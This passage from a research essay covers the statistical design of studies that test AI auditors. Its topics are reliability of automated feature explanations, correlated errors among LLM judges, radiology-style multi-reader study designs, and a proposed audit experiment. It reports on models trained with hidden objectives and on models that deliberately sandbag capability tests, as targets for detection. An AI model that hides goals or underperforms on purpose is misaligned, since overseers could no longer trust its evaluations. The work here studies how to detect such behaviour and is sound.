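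AuditBench has no clean models, so a high ICC for the auditor's successes on it would show only that the same models are easy or hard to audit from run to run. It would not show that the auditor can tell a misaligned model from a clean one.

### Reliability of automated feature explanations

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, calculated ICCs for a smaller interpretive task, describing sparse autoencoder features. As in the work of Jin and colleagues, one language model (the explainer) describes each feature and another (the scorer) tests the description. The explainer is the nearest counterpart of an auditor, since it interprets a tool's output and puts its conclusion into words.

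They scored each description in four ways:

- **Simulation:** the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection:** the scorer sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the description.
- **Purity:** the scorer rates how well passages match the description, and the score shows whether the best matches also activate the feature most.

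The features came from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. For each model, van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated how reliable the features' scores were across each change. They used the one-way ICC for repeated random draws of example texts and the two-way ICC for all other changes. The table lists the Pythia value first.

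| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Example texts drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus the texts came from | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

On three of the four measures, replacing the explainer reduced reliability much less than drawing new example texts from the same corpus. The fourth, fuzzing, was unreliable whichever was changed. An ICC near zero means that two scores for the same feature differed about as much as scores for two different features, and the slightly negative estimates mean much the same. If this pattern extends to audits, two auditors who read the same outputs may agree reasonably well, but one auditor may reach different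 conclusions from two samples of the same target model's outputs. AuditBench does not test the effect of changing the sample, because it always uses the same 50 prompts for its sparse autoencoder.

Some of the corpus's effect is legitimate, because a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on code than on encyclopedia articles. That does not explain why scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

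The averages showed little of this instability. Across the four corpora, the average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But the ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. An auditor who follows up only the top-scoring features could therefore start from an almost entirely different list on a second attempt. The descriptions remained similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing the wording would not have revealed the instability.

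The figures for explainers are the least certain. Van der Ben and colleagues compared only two, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and comparing two auditors reveals very little about how much auditors vary in general. The 95% interval for fuzzing on Pythia runs from −0.13 to 0.65. Gemini Flash also did all the scoring, so the study does not show how much the results depend on the scorer.

Scores for features also leave out most of what happens in an audit. The explainer is given its evidence and describes one feature at a time. It does not have to decide whether hundreds of features together indicate a hidden behaviour, or whether a model is safe to release. The score measures how well a description predicts activations, so two explainers can get the same score with different descriptions. An ICC of 0.85 for detection is therefore no reason to expect the same ICC for two auditors who investigate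 whole models.

### When the auditor does the questioning

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a study of behavioural audits, comes closer to a full audit, though it uses no interpretability tools. It tested SimpleAudit, a program in which an auditing model questions a target model through eight Norwegian-language scenarios about safety and law. A third model, the judge, rates the severity of any failure, and the ratings become a score from 0 to 100. The auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models of four sizes. Some targets were ordinary models, and others had lost their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

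Gautam and colleagues used partial eta-squared to measure how strongly the score depended on each role. A factor's partial eta-squared is the variation it explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values are not shares of a whole, and they add up to more than 1, because each has its own denominator. They show that the choice of auditor affected the score, even when every auditor came from the same family of models.

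If a judge takes five points off every score, the difference between two target models stays the same. Gautam and colleagues found that much of the variation between judges was of this kind. The choice of auditor, however, changed the differences between targets. Using GPT-5 as the auditor lowered the scores of all the ordinary models so much that the differences between them nearly disappeared. A two-way ICC that ignores constant severity would not correct for the auditor's effect, because that effect depended on the target.

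They also repeated each audit ten times. For ordinary target models, the score from a single run was on average 8.3 points away from the ten-run score, and the average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. The second figure understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten. With independent runs, the error in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so the average of nine would typically be nearly three points from the long-run average.

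### Differences between models and between prompts

SimpleAudit's auditors were all related models. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared models from four developers on a different interpretive task. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium each read 1,260 public comments on a proposed American rule about what food shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models recorded whether each comment supported the rule and summarized its main argument in one or two words. Each model did this with five wordings of the instructions.

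All the models identified support or opposition with 92% to 97% accuracy, but their descriptions of the arguments had much less in common. Najera and colleagues compared the sets of labels with the Jaccard index, in which 1 means identical sets. It averaged 0.13 for the same model with different instructions and 0.03 for different models. They ran each model only once with each wording of the instructions, so 0.13 reflects both the change of wording and ordinary variation between runs, which together made less difference than changing the model.

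Najera and colleagues warn that differences in vocabulary may explain part of the gap, because the index treats "food access" and "access to food" as unrelated labels. They therefore used software to group labels with similar meanings. The four models' most frequent groups still matched for only 1.4% of comments, and the models produced three or four different groups for 78.3%.

A second experiment more clearly separates differences between models from differences between repeat runs. Najera and colleagues gave the models a list of 17 categories written by experts and ran the same instructions ten times per model. Accuracy on the main argument averaged 70% for Gemini and 41% for Mistral, while the standard deviation across each model's ten runs was three points or less. Individual comments could still have changed category between runs without affecting the average. All four models now chose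 the same category for 29.9% of comments, which is a large improvement, but at least one model still chose a different category for each of the rest.

If an audit runs the same auditor model ten times, its findings could similarly look very stable even if another model would have reached a different one. It is uncertain how far this applies to auditors, because a planted behaviour has one correct description, unlike a comment, which can have several reasonable readings.

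### Whether different models make independent errors

Two models that describe comments differently may still make the same mistakes on tasks that have a right answer. A second auditor adds little if it fails on the same target models as the first.

Researchers usually measure shared errors by recording a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, then calculating the correlation $\rho$ between two models' records. If $N$ judges are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is $1 + (N-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent judges. Dividing $N$ by this factor gives the effective number of judges:

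$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

As $N$ grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judges provide less information than two independent ones.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions with one true and one false answer. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between two different models. In a simulated betting market, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 did not improve accuracy.

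With a correlation of 0.68, 16 runs of one auditor would also be worth about 1.4 independent auditors. Nobody has measured this correlation for auditors, but the ICC shows how it could arise. In the invented example where an auditor nearly always succeeds on half the target models and nearly always fails on the rest, the ICC is 0.77, which is also the correlation between the errors of any two runs. Although the runs are independent attempts at each model, they fail together on the models this auditor finds hard.

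Models from different developers give more independent judgments than copies of one model, but often not by much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8 independent judges, though this comparison somewhat favours people because people also supplied the right answers.

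More capable models may share more of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), pairs drawn from 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. This suggests that two auditors could both name the same wrong behaviour, and the developer might take their agreement as confirmation.

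Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

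Studies agree less on whether it helps to choose models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models, so changing company made no visible difference. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, across 21 combinations of model and prompt. The studies' tasks and models differ too much to say which result would hold for audits.

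The cause is also unsettled. Begin and colleagues blame preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people or other models prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models as judges with another method, GRPO, and the correlation between the models fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The two experiments measure different things, since the first compares runs of a single model and the second compares several models.

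### How much correlation is too much

Some shared error is unavoidable because some questions are hard for everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody expected gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. Even forecasters with no shared training would have correlated errors by this measure. The paper also notes that some outcomes may have been in the models' training data.

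*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions are studied. Kohli controlled for question difficulty by grouping questions according to how much people disagreed about them, then shuffling each judge's errors within the groups. After shuffling, the average correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data. This adjustment is useful but incomplete, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every language model.

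In an audit, a purely statistical correction for difficulty could remove the shared misses that matter most. If a hidden behaviour is hard for every available AI auditor to find, all of them will miss it, and the miss is equally serious for the developer whether the cause is shared training or a difficult target. The correction is still useful for deciding what to do next. Adding a human auditor should help if people find the behaviour easily, but if they also miss it, better tools are more likely to help than more auditors.

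Counting correlated verdicts as independent can also change a study's conclusions. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs of responses and tested whether ten judges preferred the better response in each pair. In up to 28% of samples, the result was statistically significant when they counted all 1,000 votes separately but not when they counted each pair once. An audit study that treats 16 runs as 16 auditors similarly overstates the certainty of its results.

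### What makes a second auditor different

An AI auditor consists of a model, its instructions and the software around it, so changing any of these makes it a different auditor in some sense. Different instructions can change the conclusions a great deal, as the personas did for AI data analysts, but the auditors' errors may still be correlated. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as a sceptic and a subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of asking for a judgement and found that judges using the same method were no more correlated than judges using different methods.

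Another way to make repeat runs differ is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy dropped by about two points. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from around 70% to 62%, and the runs were more independent partly because they made new mistakes.

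Choosing another model involves the same trade-off between independent errors and accuracy. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves. A weaker auditor can differ from a strong one by failing on models that the strong one gets right, so researchers should check how often it finds behaviours that the strong one misses.

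## Studies that cross several auditors with several target models

A study needs several target models to show whether auditors differ in the same way from one model to another, and several auditors to show how results vary with the auditor. For the same reasons, radiologists use multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies, in which several readers interpret images from several patients, usually with two imaging methods.

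The audit version crosses auditors with target models, so every auditor examines every model, usually once with a tool and once without it.

### Auditors and target models as samples

Suppose five auditors find more hidden behaviours in a set of target models with a sparse autoencoder than with chat alone. A developer with a different auditor and a different model wants to know whether the tool would help in their case too. For that developer, the study's auditors and models are samples of all the auditors who might use the tool and all the models they might audit. A different sample of either would have given a somewhat different result, so the margin of error has to allow for both sources of variation.

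Statisticians call auditors "random" when treating them as a sample from a larger group, and "fixed" when the conclusion applies only to the auditors in the study. The same terms apply to target models. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how much this choice matters, using a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They calculate how many patients a new study with five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve.

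| The conclusion applies to | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Other readers and other patients | 213 |
| These five readers and other patients | 126 |
| Other readers and these patients | 166 |

The study with 126 patients needs fewer resources because it answers a narrower question. Adding patients is also a poor way to make up for having too few readers. For the conclusion to apply to other readers and patients, a study with eight readers needs 134 patients, but one with three readers would need more than 2,000.

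Hillis and Schartz recommend using at least four readers to draw conclusions about readers in general, and Robert, Sathyamurthy and Putha recommend at least five in *MRMCsamplesize*. If a study has fewer than four, Hillis and Schartz would treat the readers as fixed and limit the conclusions to those readers. An audit study with two auditors can still be worth doing if its conclusions are limited to those two.

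### A worked example with 896 runs

The same reasoning applies to a simple average. Suppose $A$ auditors each examine $T$ target models $K$ times, and we score each run as 1 for a correct finding and 0 for an incorrect one. The variance of the mean accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{AT}^2}{AT} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{ATK}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance in general skill between auditors, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance in difficulty between target models. The interaction variance, $\sigma_{AT}^2$, comes from particular auditors having trouble with particular models, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between repeat runs. The standard error is the square root of the total.

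In this invented example, the four variance components are 0.01, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.10. They add up to 0.23, the variance of a yes-or-no score with a success rate of about 36%, which is close to the AuditBench auditor's rate with chat alone. The split among the components is a guess, because nobody has measured it for auditors.

| Study of 56 target models | The conclusion applies to | Standard error, in percentage points |
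|---|---|---|
| 1 auditor, 16 runs per model | Auditors in general | 11.1 |
| 1 auditor, 16 runs per model | That auditor alone | 4.7 |
| 1 auditor, 16 runs per model, wrongly treated as 896 independent runs | Nothing | 1.6 |
| 8 auditors, 2 runs per model each | Auditors in general | 5.5 |

With one auditor, the total is

$$0.01 + \frac{0.09}{56} + \frac{0.03}{56} + \frac{0.10}{896} \approx 0.0123,$$

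and most of it comes from the first term. Leaving that term out gives 4.7 points, which is the right figure for someone who will only ever use this auditor. Dividing the whole 0.23 by 896 gives 1.6 points, as if each run had its own auditor and its own target model. A researcher who made this mistake would report a margin of error of about 3 points either way, when the margin for auditors in general is about 22.

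The study with one auditor can't produce the figure of 11.1 by itself, because it contains no information about $\sigma_A^2$. We assumed a value for the example. In practice, a researcher with one auditor can calculate only the 4.7 and has to say that it doesn't cover other auditors.

With one auditor and 896 runs, the standard error is 11.1, and even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce it to 11.0. Dividing the same 896 runs among two auditors reduces it to 8.4, among four to 6.6, among eight to 5.5 and among sixteen to 4.9. With 56 target models, the standard error can't fall below 4.0 however many auditors take part, because the models are also a sample.

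### Fully crossed and split-plot designs

In a fully crossed design, every auditor examines every target model under every tool condition. According to Hillis and Schartz, this makes the best use of a given number of readers and cases. But eight auditors, 56 models and two tool conditions would require 896 audits even without repeats, which is far too many for people.

A split-plot design divides the auditors and target models into groups, and each auditor examines only the models in their own group. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes VIPER, a mammography study that divided 20 readers into four groups of five. In one part of the study, each reader read 109 of the 436 cases, for a total of 2,180 readings per imaging method. A fully crossed design would have needed 8,720.

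For the same number of readings, a split-plot study can be more precise than a fully crossed one if more cases are available. Readings of the same case are correlated, so a twentieth reading of one mammogram adds less information than a first reading of another. Gallas compares a split-plot design with a fully crossed design that had two and a half times as many readings. The standard error for the area under the curve was 0.023 in the split-plot design and 0.041 in the fully crossed one. Much of the gain probably came from including more women with cancer, 80 in the split-plot design compared with 30 in the fully crossed one.

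The choice between a fully crossed and a split-plot design depends on whether target models or auditors' time is scarcer. Another run by an AI agent is easy to add, but a new target model has to be trained and checked, so AI auditors suit a fully crossed design. Human auditors' time is likely to be the scarcest resource, and a split-plot design takes less of it.

Some medical studies give each reader a different set of cases. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), the investigators had few readers with limited time, so they planned for four readers to read 160 different cases each. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, on prostate scans, divided 480 cases among 16 readers in the same way. This design is enough to compare two methods, but it can't measure agreement because no two readers share a case. It also can't show whether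 a reader with a poor score was less skilled or had harder cases.

One compromise is to give some of the cases to a second reader. *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* did this for 93 of its 188 cases. The study also balanced the random allocation by tumour type and by whether the cancer had spread, and gave no reader cases from their own hospital. Similarly, an audit study should not assign auditors models they helped to train.

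Hillis and Schartz describe another design that uses different readers for each imaging method, which is necessary when people have trained in only one of them. This design needs more readings to have the same chance of detecting a difference. In their example, ten readers per method make 2,700 readings in total, while eight readers who use both methods make 2,144. A study of human auditors who each know only one tool would also need separate groups, so training them in both tools may take less work.

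Studies can also have irregular designs. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) covers studies in which readers have random workloads or receive random batches of cases. This is useful for audits, where one auditor may have time for 20 models and another for only five.

### Reading order and washout

A reader who sees the same case twice may remember it, which can make the second method look better than it is. Researchers usually handle this with a crossover design. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, a 2026 study of heart scans, split six readers into two groups, each with one junior resident, one experienced resident and one expert. One group read the first 60 cases with a colour map from an AI tool and the other 59 without it, while the other group did the opposite. At least two weeks later, the groups swapped conditions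 and read the cases again, for a total of 1,428 readings.

The gap between sessions is called a washout. Robert and colleagues give four weeks as typical, but *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found gaps from a few hours to two months. It warns that people may remember difficult cases for a long time, and that their standards for a diagnosis may change over a long gap.

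Some studies have no washout period. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, another review, lists four studies in which readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output and then revised their answer. This design is reasonable if doctors will use the tool the same way, but any improvement may come partly from the second look.

A washout period is unlikely to work for human auditors. A radiologist can forget one film among hundreds, but an auditor who has spent days discovering that a model secretly favours Russia won't forget it in a month. Each person should therefore examine a given target model only once, either with the tool or without it, and other auditors should examine it under the other condition. AI agents can examine the same model under both conditions, as long as each run starts without a record of the others.

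Auditors who learn partway through a study that they missed a behaviour may search the remaining models differently. Researchers should therefore withhold results until every auditor has finished.

### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Accuracy is easy to average, but some measures of performance, such as the area under the curve, exist only for a whole set of cases. In 1995, Obuchowski and Rockette proposed a method that works for both. It starts from each auditor's overall score under each tool condition:

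$$\hat{\theta}_{ij} = \mu + c_i + a_j + (ca)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The score of auditor $j$ under condition $i$ is the sum of an overall average $\mu$, the effect $c_i$ of the tool condition, the auditor's general skill $a_j$, the extra benefit or harm $(ca)_{ij}$ that this auditor gets from this condition, and an error $\varepsilon_{ij}$. The error includes variation due to which target models happened to be in the study and variation between an auditor's repeat runs.

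Ordinary analysis of variance assumes that errors are independent. Here they aren't, because the auditors examine the same target models. If the set happens to contain many easy ones, everybody's score goes up. The model therefore has three covariances, which measure how far two errors move together:

- $\text{Cov}_1$ is for the same auditor under different tool conditions.
- $\text{Cov}_2$ is for different auditors under the same tool condition.
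- $\text{Cov}_3$ is for different auditors under different tool conditions.

The difference between $\text{Cov}_2$ and $\text{Cov}_3$ matters most. Suppose the set happens to include many models on which a tool works unusually well. All the auditors who use the tool then score higher with it, but their scores without it don't change, so $\text{Cov}_2$ becomes larger than $\text{Cov}_3$. In the study of aortic scans, two readers' errors had a correlation of 0.43 when they read the same kind of scan and 0.30 when they read different kinds.

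Researchers can estimate the covariances with the jackknife, which removes one target model at a time, recalculates every score and records which scores move together. The test statistic is

$$F = \frac{MS_C}{MS_{CA} + A\,\max(\widehat{\text{Cov}}_2 - \widehat{\text{Cov}}_3,\; 0)},$$

where $MS_C$ measures the difference between the average scores under the tool conditions and $MS_{CA}$ measures how much that difference varies between auditors. With two conditions, this simplifies to

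$$F = \frac{\bar{d}^{\,2}}{s_d^2/A + 2\max(\widehat{\text{Cov}}_2 - \widehat{\text{Cov}}_3,\; 0)}.$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the auditors' average gain from the tool, and $s_d^2$ is the variance of their individual gains. The numerator is the square of the average gain, and the denominator is an estimate of the average gain's variance. The first part of the denominator shrinks as more auditors join the study. The second part comes from the choice of target models and shrinks only when more target models are added.

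Researchers compare $F$ with an F distribution that has 1 and $df_2$ degrees of freedom. If $D$ is the whole denominator of the simplified formula, then

$$df_2 = (A-1)\left(\frac{D}{s_d^2/A}\right)^2.$$

Suppose six auditors gain 2, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 14 percentage points from a tool. The average gain is 8 points and $s_d^2$ is 22.4. If the conclusion applies only to these target models, the second part of the denominator drops out and the test is an ordinary paired t test. $F$ is $64/3.73$, or 17.1, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 3.0 to 13.0 points.

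Now suppose that $\text{Cov}_2$ exceeds $\text{Cov}_3$ by 8 squared percentage points. The denominator rises to 19.73, $F$ falls to 3.2, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 16.8. All six auditors did better with the tool, so it would very probably help other auditors on these models. But the study does not establish whether it would help on different models.

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz had proposed another method in 1992, which analyses individual cases instead of overall scores. It gives each case a "pseudovalue", which measures how much the overall score depends on that case:

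$$\text{pseudovalue}_k = N\hat{\theta} - (N-1)\hat{\theta}_{(-k)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases and $\hat{\theta}_{(-k)}$ is the score without case $k$. The method then runs an ordinary analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, with tool condition, reader and case as factors. When the score is the share of correct findings, each pseudovalue is 1 for a correct finding and 0 for an incorrect one. Hillis and Schartz note that, in a fully crossed study, the method is equivalent to the Obuchowski-Rockette method with jackknife covariances. Robert and colleagues prefer the Obuchowski-Rockette version because its terms describe real scores and so are easier to interpret.

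The U-statistic method that Gallas presents doesn't assume a statistical model of how scores arise. The area under the curve compares every case that has the disease with every case that doesn't, so its variance has seven components. In an audit, the first three come from the clean models, the misaligned models and the pairing of the two. The fourth comes from the auditors, and the last three come from the auditors' interactions with each of the first three. Each component has its own divisor, such as the number of clean models, so adding misaligned models doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few clean ones. The method also handles split-plot and irregular designs, which makes it the most flexible of the three methods for audits with people.

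### Human auditing games

The human auditing game of 2025 had several auditors but only one target model. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team that failed had no access to the model's training data.

That team may have failed because it was less skilled or because it had less access. The game can't distinguish between these explanations, because no team examined a second model with a different level of access. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, this team would still have had a one in four chance of failing.

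Some later evidence suggests that access mattered. In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game and found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. But the agents won only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and they had weaknesses that people don't share, such as losing track of a long investigation. A skilled human team might therefore not need the same tools.

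Even setting access aside, three successes out of four give a 95% interval of about 30% to 95% for the success rate of such teams, and only on this one model. The game was still a valuable demonstration that people can find a hidden objective without knowing in advance what it is.

A later game with human auditors had the opposite design, with one team and several target models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell which models were deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities. A team of three or four people examined five models in a trial game and five harder ones in the final. Unlike AuditBench, both games included harmless models, some with odd behaviors meant to cause false alarms.

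In the first phase of the final game, the team classified one of the five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. The team did not know its earlier results, but it spent another 80 person-hours on the same five models. This resembles a reading study with no washout period between readings, and the totals don't show whether the new tool or the extra time made the difference.

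The details favour the tool. The team had missed one model, then caught it when its test scores jumped after training on one correct answer. But Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team are too few to estimate detection rates.

### Studies with AI auditors

AuditBench has many more target models, but it estimates success rates for only one auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger agent might make better use of text completion, which Haiku mostly ignored.

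The 56 target models also provide less information than 56 independent ones would, because they are four versions each of 14 behaviours. In the worst case, the four versions of a behaviour would be equally hard to audit, and the set would be equivalent to only 14 independent models. The standard error for one auditor alone in the invented example would then be 9.3 points instead of 4.7. The true value is probably between the two, because the training method strongly affects how hard a model is to audit. Averaged over all tool conditions, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest of the four training configurations and 22.2% for the hardest.

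Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools using 12 target models that covered six of the behaviours. This was a sensible way to save computing time, but those six behaviours are therefore not a fresh test of the tools. One of them is scepticism about AI regulation, which the sparse autoencoder helped Haiku to find.

The SimpleAudit study by Gautam and colleagues varied both auditors and target models, but nearly all its auditors came from one model family, and it used no interpretability tools.

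*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of auditors, but its task was much narrower than an audit. An AI agent read a conversation in which a model had behaved unexpectedly, then predicted whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. For example, a model misread some code, and the agent had to say whether renaming two variables would prevent the error. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

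None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one of them. The evidence that it applies to other target models is weaker, because the main comparison drew its many behaviours from only two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B.

In auditing games, by contrast, the same kinds of tools have helped. The target models in those games were narrowly trained to have a particular behaviour, while the behaviours here arose on their own. Karvonen and colleagues think this difference could matter, but they also gave the agents a different task, so it is hard to know which change is responsible.

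### Tools that help on some models and hurt on others

A tool's average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. In AuditBench, for example, chat alone and summaries from Petri, the automated auditing tool, gave very different results on two behaviours. Each count covers 16 runs on each of four target models.

| Behaviour | Chat alone | Chat with Petri summaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
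| Protects animals by withholding information | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 | −23 |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 | +24 |
| Both | 77 of 128 | 78 of 128 | +1 |

Petri lowered the success rate by 36 percentage points on one behaviour and raised it by 38 on the other, so the totals with and without it are almost identical. Statisticians call such a difference in effect an interaction between tool and target model. Had the study included only one of these behaviours, Petri would have appeared either harmful or helpful, depending on which one.

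Solving this problem depends on how many different behaviours the study includes. More runs can't solve it, because both results are already fairly precise for the models in question. Across all 14 behaviours, Petri's success rate was 30.9% and chat alone's was 35.5%, a difference of 4.6 points. If Petri's effect varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the average over 14 behaviours would have a standard error of $20/\sqrt{14}$, or about 5.3 points, and the difference would be compatible with Petri not lowering the success rate on average.

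The tools' effect also depends on how the target model was trained. On models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and were trained with SFT to conceal it, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models trained with KTO, the same tools did between three and four percentage points worse than chat. A developer can't tell which of these groups its model resembles, so a single average is a poor basis for choosing a tool. Researchers should report the effect separately for each kind of target model, as Sheshadri and colleagues do.

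A tool can also help one auditor and distract another. AuditBench can't show this because it has only one auditor. The term $(ca)_{ij}$ in the Obuchowski-Rockette model represents this interaction between tool and auditor. Measuring it is one of the main reasons to include several auditors.

### A feasible design for testing a tool

A study of whether a tool improves audits could use eight human auditors and 24 target models. Half of the models would each have a different planted behaviour, so that finding one gives no clue to the others. The other half would have no planted behaviour but a similar amount of harmless training, because otherwise auditors might learn to identify the models with planted behaviours by their extra training alone. The behaviours would have to be new, since expert auditors have probably read about those in AuditBench.

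The models form four sets of six, each with three misaligned models and three clean ones.

| Auditors | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | With tool | Without tool | | |
| 3 and 4 | Without tool | With tool | | |
| 5 and 6 | | | With tool | Without tool |
| 7 and 8 | | | Without tool | With tool |

This is a split-plot design with a crossover. Each auditor examines 12 different models, six with the tool and six without. Every model has four auditors, two under each condition. An unusually skilled auditor or an unusually easy model therefore benefits both conditions equally. Having two auditors per model in each condition also lets the study measure agreement with and without the tool, though 24 models are too few to estimate kappa precisely.

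Researchers should randomise the order of the models and have half of the auditors start with the tool. Each auditor would give a yes-or-no verdict, describe any behaviour they find, and rate how suspicious the model seems from 0 to 100. VIPER similarly collected a decision and a more detailed score. The rating is useful because a tool might just make auditors flag more models, which would raise both detections and false alarms.

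The share of misaligned models in the set can also affect the auditors. In VIPER, readers sent more women for further tests when the set contained more cancers, although their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer hardly changed. All auditors should therefore receive the same information about how common misalignment is in the set. Their flag rates on a half-misaligned set probably won't carry over to ordinary audits.

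The 96 human audits would take a lot of time but would be possible. Taylor and colleagues allowed 40 person-hours for five simple models, or 8 hours per model, and 160 for the first phase with five harder ones, or 32 hours per model. At 8 hours per model, each of the eight auditors would need 96 hours, about two and a half working weeks. At 32 hours, each would need nearly ten weeks, and the study would probably have to use fewer models.

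Eight AI auditors, from as many developers as possible, could then audit the same 24 models in a fully crossed design, with each auditor making two runs per model under each condition. That makes 768 runs, about 7% of the number in AuditBench.

The precision depends on how much the tool's benefit varies. Suppose the benefit has a standard deviation of 15 points between auditors and 25 points between target models, and the other components are the same as in the earlier example. The standard error of the average benefit would then be about 10.4 points for the human auditors and 7.7 for the AI auditors. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the true benefit would have to be nearly three times the standard error, or roughly 29 points for the human auditors and 22 for the AI auditors.

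Only a very effective tool would show a detectable improvement in the test with human auditors. The best tool in AuditBench improved on chat alone by 22.5 points, a difference that the AI auditors would have a fair chance of detecting but the human auditors might well miss. Increasing the AI auditors' runs from two to sixteen would reduce their standard error to 7.4 points, while doubling the number of target models would reduce it to 6.6, so money for extra runs would be better spent on new target models.

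### Are there enough expert auditors?

A serious objection to this design is that eight expert auditors may not be available. Anthropic describes recruiting enough of them for statistically meaningful results as "near-impossible". People who can use interpretability tools well and spare several weeks are hard to find, and each can play a given game only once.

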